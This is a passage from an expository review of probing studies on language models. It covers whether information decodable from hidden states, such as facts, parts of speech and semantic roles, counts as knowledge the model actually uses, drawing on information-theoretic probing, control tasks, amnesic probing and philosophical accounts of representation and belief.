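The content of the reasoning accounts for much of the remaining improvement. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning and removed statements that gave away the answer. Giving this list to the same model with reasoning off recovered most of the improvement in pass@*k*. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly but did so after receiving a list of the first nine. Meaningless text of the same length did not have this effect.

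Recalling wrong facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct and 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions probably cause both kinds of error, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate with wrong facts against the rate with correct ones and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.86, and they take a slope below 1 as evidence that wrong facts do harm. But some rates came from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the rates with correct facts flattens the line even if wrong facts have no effect. The last two rows of the table have a related weakness, since a model may recall only correct facts because it knows the subject well.

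Models do not always reason about facts as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 points on the question set TriviaQA and 1.3 points on Natural Questions. The same instruction did not help on mathematics, where reasoning models have had much more practice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved the models' access to stored facts.

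*Inside-Out* and *Thinking to Recall* both include Qwen3-32B and questions from EntityQuestions. Running both papers' tests on the same questions would show whether reasoning helps the model produce answers that the probe ranks first but the model otherwise never generates. If reasoning recovered those answers much more often than other missing answers, that would be good evidence that the probe had found stored facts. If it did not, either the probe responds to plausibility or reasoning cannot retrieve the facts that the probe detects.

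## What a successful probe shows, and when unused information counts as knowledge

When a probe finds correct answers that a model does not give, its success may come more from the probe's training than from anything the model has learned. Even if the model's hidden states do contain the information, it is unclear whether a model that does not use the information knows it.

### The data processing argument

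A probe that recovers who did what to whom from BERT's hidden states finds something the sentence already contained, since anyone who reads English can work it out from the words. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this observation into a theorem. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which a hidden state *R* reduces uncertainty about a property *T*:

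*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the average number of bits needed to encode the property without the hidden state, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the average number needed with it. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*), so subtracting the loss from *H*(*T*) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the strongest probe available, although many researchers prefer simple ones.

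The proof has three steps:

1. Computing something from data cannot add information about anything else (the data processing inequality). BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they hold at most as much information about *T* as the sentence does.
2. No two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states. There are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences, so a coincidence has practically no chance of occurring. In principle, one could therefore compute the sentence back from its hidden states, which means that the sentence holds at most as much information as they do.
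3. The two amounts are therefore equal.

The proof ignores the limited precision of computers. It also does not depend on anything BERT has learned. It applies equally to a network with random weights, as long as different sentences give different hidden states, so the amount of information cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

The argument extends to facts. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" has one right answer, and a reader who knew every fact could derive it from the question. By this measure, the question contains all the information about its answer, whether or not a model has learned that answer.

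Pimentel and colleagues also compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information as fastText's, because they also identify the word. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT, because probes with limited training data cannot extract all the information in the vectors. For grammatical links between words, the estimate was higher for BERT in every language, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should work on defining and measuring how easy information is to extract.

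### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages about an opponent's plans. The messages have high mutual information with the plans, but they are useless to someone who cannot decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set *V* of predictors that a reader is able to use:

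*H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*) over all predictors *f* in *V*

*I*<sub>*V*</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | nothing) − *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

Here *f*[*X*](*Y*) is the probability the predictor gives to the right value of *Y* after seeing *X*. The set *V* must allow the predictor to ignore *X*, so usable information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

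In this invented example, the four sentences below are equally likely, and the property is whether the doctor pays. The hidden state consists of the two numbers in the middle columns.

| Sentence | Doctor comes first | Passive | Doctor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor paid the actor | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the doctor | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| The doctor was paid by the actor | 1 | 1 | No |
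| The actor paid the doctor | 0 | 0 | No |

Without the hidden state, each answer has one bit of uncertainty. The two numbers together determine the answer, so the mutual information is also one bit. But a linear classifier can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers, and no weighted sum separates the "yes" rows from the "no" rows. The best it can do is give each answer a probability of 50%, so the usable information is zero.

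Now suppose that the next layer adds a third number, which is 1 only if both of the others are 1. The first number plus the second minus twice the third is 1 in the "yes" rows and 0 in the "no" rows. A linear classifier can now get arbitrarily close to certainty, so the usable information rises to one bit. The layer has put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use, without adding any mutual information. Pretraining can do the same, so the data processing argument does not make probing pointless.

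What a probe shows about the utilization gap therefore depends on whether it reads the model's vectors in a similar way to the downstream classifier. A linear probe of the marker's final hidden state measures what a new head on a frozen model could use. The probes for semantic roles don't measure this, because they read the words' own vectors. Full finetuning is much less limited than training only a new head, because it can also change the layers below.

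The definition of usable information assumes that the reader finds the best predictor in the set, however many examples that takes. Description length takes the number of examples needed into account. So does a measure in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), which describes a reader with limited data. Like usable information, this measure can violate the data processing inequality.

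Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, judge a representation and a probe together by how probable the pair makes the correct labels, averaged over the probe's possible weights before training. A probe that is too simple makes the labels improbable, and so does one flexible enough to fit almost any labels. Earlier studies had sometimes found random representations as good as pretrained ones, which Immer and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With their measure, random representations did not outperform pretrained ones on any of 28 tasks, though fastText outperformed BERT on some. They argue that probing should measure how much a representation helps a model learn a task. Lovering and colleagues did something close to this when they finetuned the whole model as a probe.

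### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. They probed ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, for 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "doctor" might always count as a past-tense verb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

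| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

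Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it memorised the real tags. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so researchers should not prefer probes that are bad at it. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. Control tasks are also less informative about semantic roles, because the same noun can be the doer in one sentence and the target in the next, though a probe could still gain some accuracy by memorising which nouns usually act.

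### Probes of random features

Even a probe that cannot memorise its training data can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain that a wide network with random weights computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered a point's two coordinates almost perfectly from both random and trained networks about 100 units wide.

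The networks differed in how well the coordinates predicted their hidden states. At a width of 1,024 units, the coordinates explained about 20% of the variance in the random network's hidden states, 78% in a network trained to report the coordinates, and 99% when the training also penalised large weights. A linear probe can therefore be accurate even when most of the variation in the hidden states is unrelated to the property it predicts.

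Kutluozen and colleagues then tested image models on drawings of people and animals. A linear probe on DINOv3, a pretrained model, recovered 88% of the variance in the figures' positions. When the model had random weights, the probe recovered 33%, or 66% when they tuned it better. The positions explained 18% of the variance in the pretrained model's hidden states, compared with 2% for random weights. When they trained a probe on one drawing style and tested it on another, the correlation between predicted and real positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

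They did not test language models, although they expect the same checks to apply. The share of variance also does not measure use, since a property that accounts for little of a hidden state's variance may still determine the output. The transfer test is more relevant to knowledge, and probes of language models have failed a similar one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that judged from hidden states whether statements were true. These probes scored over 80% on common facts, but between 40% and 60% when the researchers added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had learned a feature that correlated with truth in the original statements but was not truth itself.

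### Properties that the task never required

A network can also encode a property that does not help with its training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) selected 69,652 MNLI pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model distinguish the labels. They trained older kinds of sentence encoders on these pairs and, for comparison, on the same number of ordinary MNLI pairs. A probe then recovered tense from one recurrent encoder with 82.8% accuracy after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

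Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, the two figures for tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which is still above chance. Training on data where tense varied still made little difference.

The program that selected the pairs made some errors, so a few sentences in other tenses probably remained. An artificial task avoids this problem. The encoder had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe on the encoder's output predicted whether a string contained a *c* far more accurately than chance, though the letter was irrelevant to the task. Encoders with smaller hidden states retained less of this information.

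These encoders were not transformers, but the result applies to the finetuned BERT models that fail on HANS. Their hidden states may retain information about semantic roles from pretraining, although the models rarely need it for MNLI. If so, the probe's success is consistent with the classifier's failure, just as a network can detect a *c* without using that information.

### Removing a property and watching the output

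Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the hidden states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the last layer of the smaller BERT model. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from the hidden states, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

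BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words predicted after deletion | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
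| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Information about parts of speech clearly matters for predicting words, because deleting it did much more damage than deleting random directions. Phrase boundaries do not seem to matter at this layer, although a probe could read them with over 83% accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was practically unrelated to how much damage deletion did.

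Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT needs the grammatical links, but the control does not support this well. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves little of the representation, and random deletion alone lowered accuracy to 12.3%.

In this test, the input included the word that BERT had to predict, so BERT could mostly copy it. With the word hidden, as in most of BERT's pretraining, accuracy was 57.7%. Deleting information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. The corresponding random deletions lowered it to 57.5% and 57.3%. The boundaries may therefore have a slight effect when BERT has to rely on context.

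*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) shows that two newer methods remove a property more selectively than the original, which also makes random changes to the hidden states. This extra damage would make a property look more important than it is, so it casts some doubt on the large drops in accuracy but not on the result for phrase boundaries. A stronger reason for caution is that the method deletes the property only from the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. The method also leaves behind any information that only a nonlinear probe could detect.

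### Which results about the gap hold up

Many findings on the utilization gap come from the models' own answers and do not rely on a classifier probe. These include the failures on HANS, the improvement after training on a few hundred sentences with swapped subjects and objects, and the facts that a model stops stating after finetuning. XTRAEVAL uses prompt probes. Its main weakness is that a model can guess the right answer, so it needs the random-network and unknown-fact controls proposed earlier.

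Comparisons that apply the same probe to different networks are also fairly reliable. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li's probes had the same capacity to memorise for networks trained on single biographies as for those trained on varied ones, so the large difference in probe accuracy must come from the networks. Mendelson and Belinkov's finding that word overlap becomes easier to extract after debiasing is reliable for the same reason, as long as it is not taken to show that the model uses that information.

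The evidence for semantic roles is weaker. Much of the probe's accuracy does not depend on pretraining, and the studies discussed here did not remove the roles from a model finetuned on MNLI. If ordinary finetuning leaves the roles unused, removing them should barely change that model's answers, but removing them from a model also trained on swapped sentences should undo much of its improvement on HANS.

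*Inside-Out* needs a similar test, because its controls for memorisation do not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. If shifting the hidden states along the probe's direction changed whether the model judged an answer correct, the result would connect the hidden knowledge to the model's behaviour.

### The argument for unused knowledge

In the example of the 1,000 capitals, the unchanged model completed "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". After finetuning on statements about other capitals, the classifier labelled both the statement about Canberra and the one about Sydney as true. The argument that it knows the capital but does not use this knowledge has five premises:

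1. Before finetuning, the model gives the right completion, and not by a lucky guess.
2. A model that does so knows the fact.
3. Finetuning on other facts leaves this knowledge in place.
4. If the classifier used the fact, it would label the statement about Sydney false.
5. It labels that statement true.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that the classifier knows the fact, and premises 4 and 5 imply that it does not use the fact. Premise 5 is an observation, and controls for guessing can support premise 1. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are open to dispute.

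### Whether knowledge requires use

Philosophers have mostly discussed premise 2 by asking what it takes for a system to represent something. On informational theories, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reviews, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. A successful probe is then direct evidence of representation. But if any mutual information is enough, the data processing argument makes representation trivial, because the hidden states of a random network would represent every property of the input. An informational theory therefore needs some restriction, such as counting only the information that a particular reader can use.

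Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds use as a condition. Hidden states represent a property for a given task if they meet three criteria:

- They carry information about the property, which a successful probe can establish.
- The system uses that information to perform the task. To test this, researchers alter a hidden state so that every plausible probe becomes less certain of the property, while probes for other properties give the same results as before. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information.
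- The hidden states could misrepresent the property. In such a case, correcting the hidden state should improve the output.

Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. They concern properties of the input, such as a word's part of speech, so applying them to facts about the world is an extension. The misrepresentation criterion can distinguish between two explanations of the HANS errors. A classifier may get "The doctor was paid by the actor" wrong because its hidden states represent the doctor as the one who paid, in which case correcting those states should correct the answer. If the hidden states already represent the roles correctly and changing that representation doesn't affect the answer, the classifier is not using it.

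On Harding's account, whether a model represents the fact about Canberra depends on the task. The original model may well represent it for the task of completing sentences, while the classifier does not represent it for the task of judging them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. This objection matters here because the claim that a model knows something but does not use it assumes that knowledge carries over from one task to another.

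Herrmann and Levinstein set standards for belief, which most accounts of knowledge require. An internal state is more like a belief the better it meets four conditions:

- Accuracy: it should be right about most claims on which the model can be expected to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should give consistent results for rephrased, negated and combined sentences.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across subjects.
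- Use: it should guide the model's output in the way a belief would.

They illustrate use with a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers shift its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the belief. Such tests are harder to interpret than those for grammar, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its goal.

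By these standards, the model's belief about Canberra is at best partial. Its correct completion is some evidence of accuracy and use. Labelling both cities as the capital is incoherent, but Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in the hidden states, which might differ between the two statements even though the labels don't. A probe for truth would have to show this difference and also work for negated sentences.

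Experimental definitions of knowledge also give different results for this case. For Petroni and colleagues, the right completion is enough. By the stricter standard of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, it shows only that the model has encoded the fact. *Inside-Out* would test whether the model ranks Canberra above other cities, and the ranking may depend on the scoring function. The traditional philosophical definition, justified true belief, does not settle the case either, because it is unclear what would justify a model's belief. Even if a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it, the model may complete sentences reliably but judge them unreliably.

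### Whether the finetuned model is still the same model

Premise 3 assumes that what was true of the original model is still true of the classifier. Finetuning changes all the weights and replaces the output layer, so the classifier's error might be weak evidence about what the original model knew. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require that a model's beliefs stay consistent while training changes its weights, though they expect models to remain fairly stable under light finetuning.

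The utilization gap measures how much of the original model's knowledge is available after finetuning, so it does not depend on premise 3. This matters to developers whether the rest of the knowledge was lost or is still there but unused. But a claim of unused knowledge requires one model to know a fact and fail to use it at the same time.

The evidence on this premise is mixed. Long finetuning on unknown facts made Gekhman and colleagues' model fail on many facts it had known well, but brief finetuning on known facts did almost no harm. Gong and colleagues' prompts restored many correct answers, so a finetuned model can keep knowledge it fails to state.

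This problem does not arise for chat models, because their answers and hidden states come from the same weights. But the evidence that they know more than they state often comes from a probe, which leaves premises 1 and 2 in doubt instead of premise 3.

### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, their actual use of it. Someone who loses track of a long sentence may still know every rule of grammar in it. Similarly, a model might know a fact but fail a test of it because the test also requires, for instance, reading an unfamiliar format, combining the fact with another, or answering without writing anything first.

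When Allen-Zhu and Li asked whether a person's birth month was even or odd, for example, the network made far fewer errors if it could write the month first. Its errors on the direct question are therefore poor evidence that it did not know the month.

The competence defence supports the first half of the conclusion, that the model knows the fact, but it weakens premise 4 and therefore the second half, that the model does not use the fact. If a classifier can retrieve the capital of Australia and still mislabel the statement for some other reason, its error does not show that it left the fact unused.

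It also needs limits, because one could explain away any failure as a problem of performance. Researchers can check by supplying the fact. If the model still fails, the other demands of the task caused at least part of the failure. If it succeeds, it had probably lacked access to the fact. With the news articles in the prompt, Li and Goyal's models did much better but still made errors, so lack of access was the main problem, though not the only one. Success can also mislead, because a soft prompt that has learned the most common answers can make a model perform better than its knowledge warrants.

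### Two cases compared

The table applies these views to the capital of Australia and to the phrase boundaries that Elazar and colleagues deleted from BERT's last layer.

| View | Right completion, wrong label | Readable property, no effect when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying information is enough | Represented | Represented |
| Harding's criteria | Represented for completing sentences, but probably not for labelling them | Not represented for predicting words |
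| Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria | Partly like a belief | Would fail on use, though the criteria are meant for beliefs |
| Knowledge requires right answers in every format | Not known | Does not apply, as there is no answer to judge |
| Competence can exceed performance | Known, if other demands explain the error | No sign of competence in the model's output |

The purely informational view gives the same answer in both columns, and would give it even for a capital the model had never learned, so it is little help in deciding what a model knows. The other views differ on Canberra, but none of them counts the phrase boundaries as knowledge on the present evidence.

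The main difference between the cases is that the model has used the fact about Canberra at least once, to complete a sentence. If the completion was not a guess and the finetuned model can still produce it, it is reasonable to say that the model knows the fact in a limited sense but fails to apply it to a new task. The model shows no comparable behaviour for the phrase boundaries, so "decodable information" describes them better than "knowledge", at least until someone shows that an earlier layer uses them.

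Semantic roles in BERT once looked much like the phrase boundaries, because a probe could read them but the MNLI classifier seemed not to use them. Min and colleagues' experiment showed that BERT already had some grammar it could use, which makes semantic roles more like the Canberra case. However, this grammar may not be the same information that the probe read.
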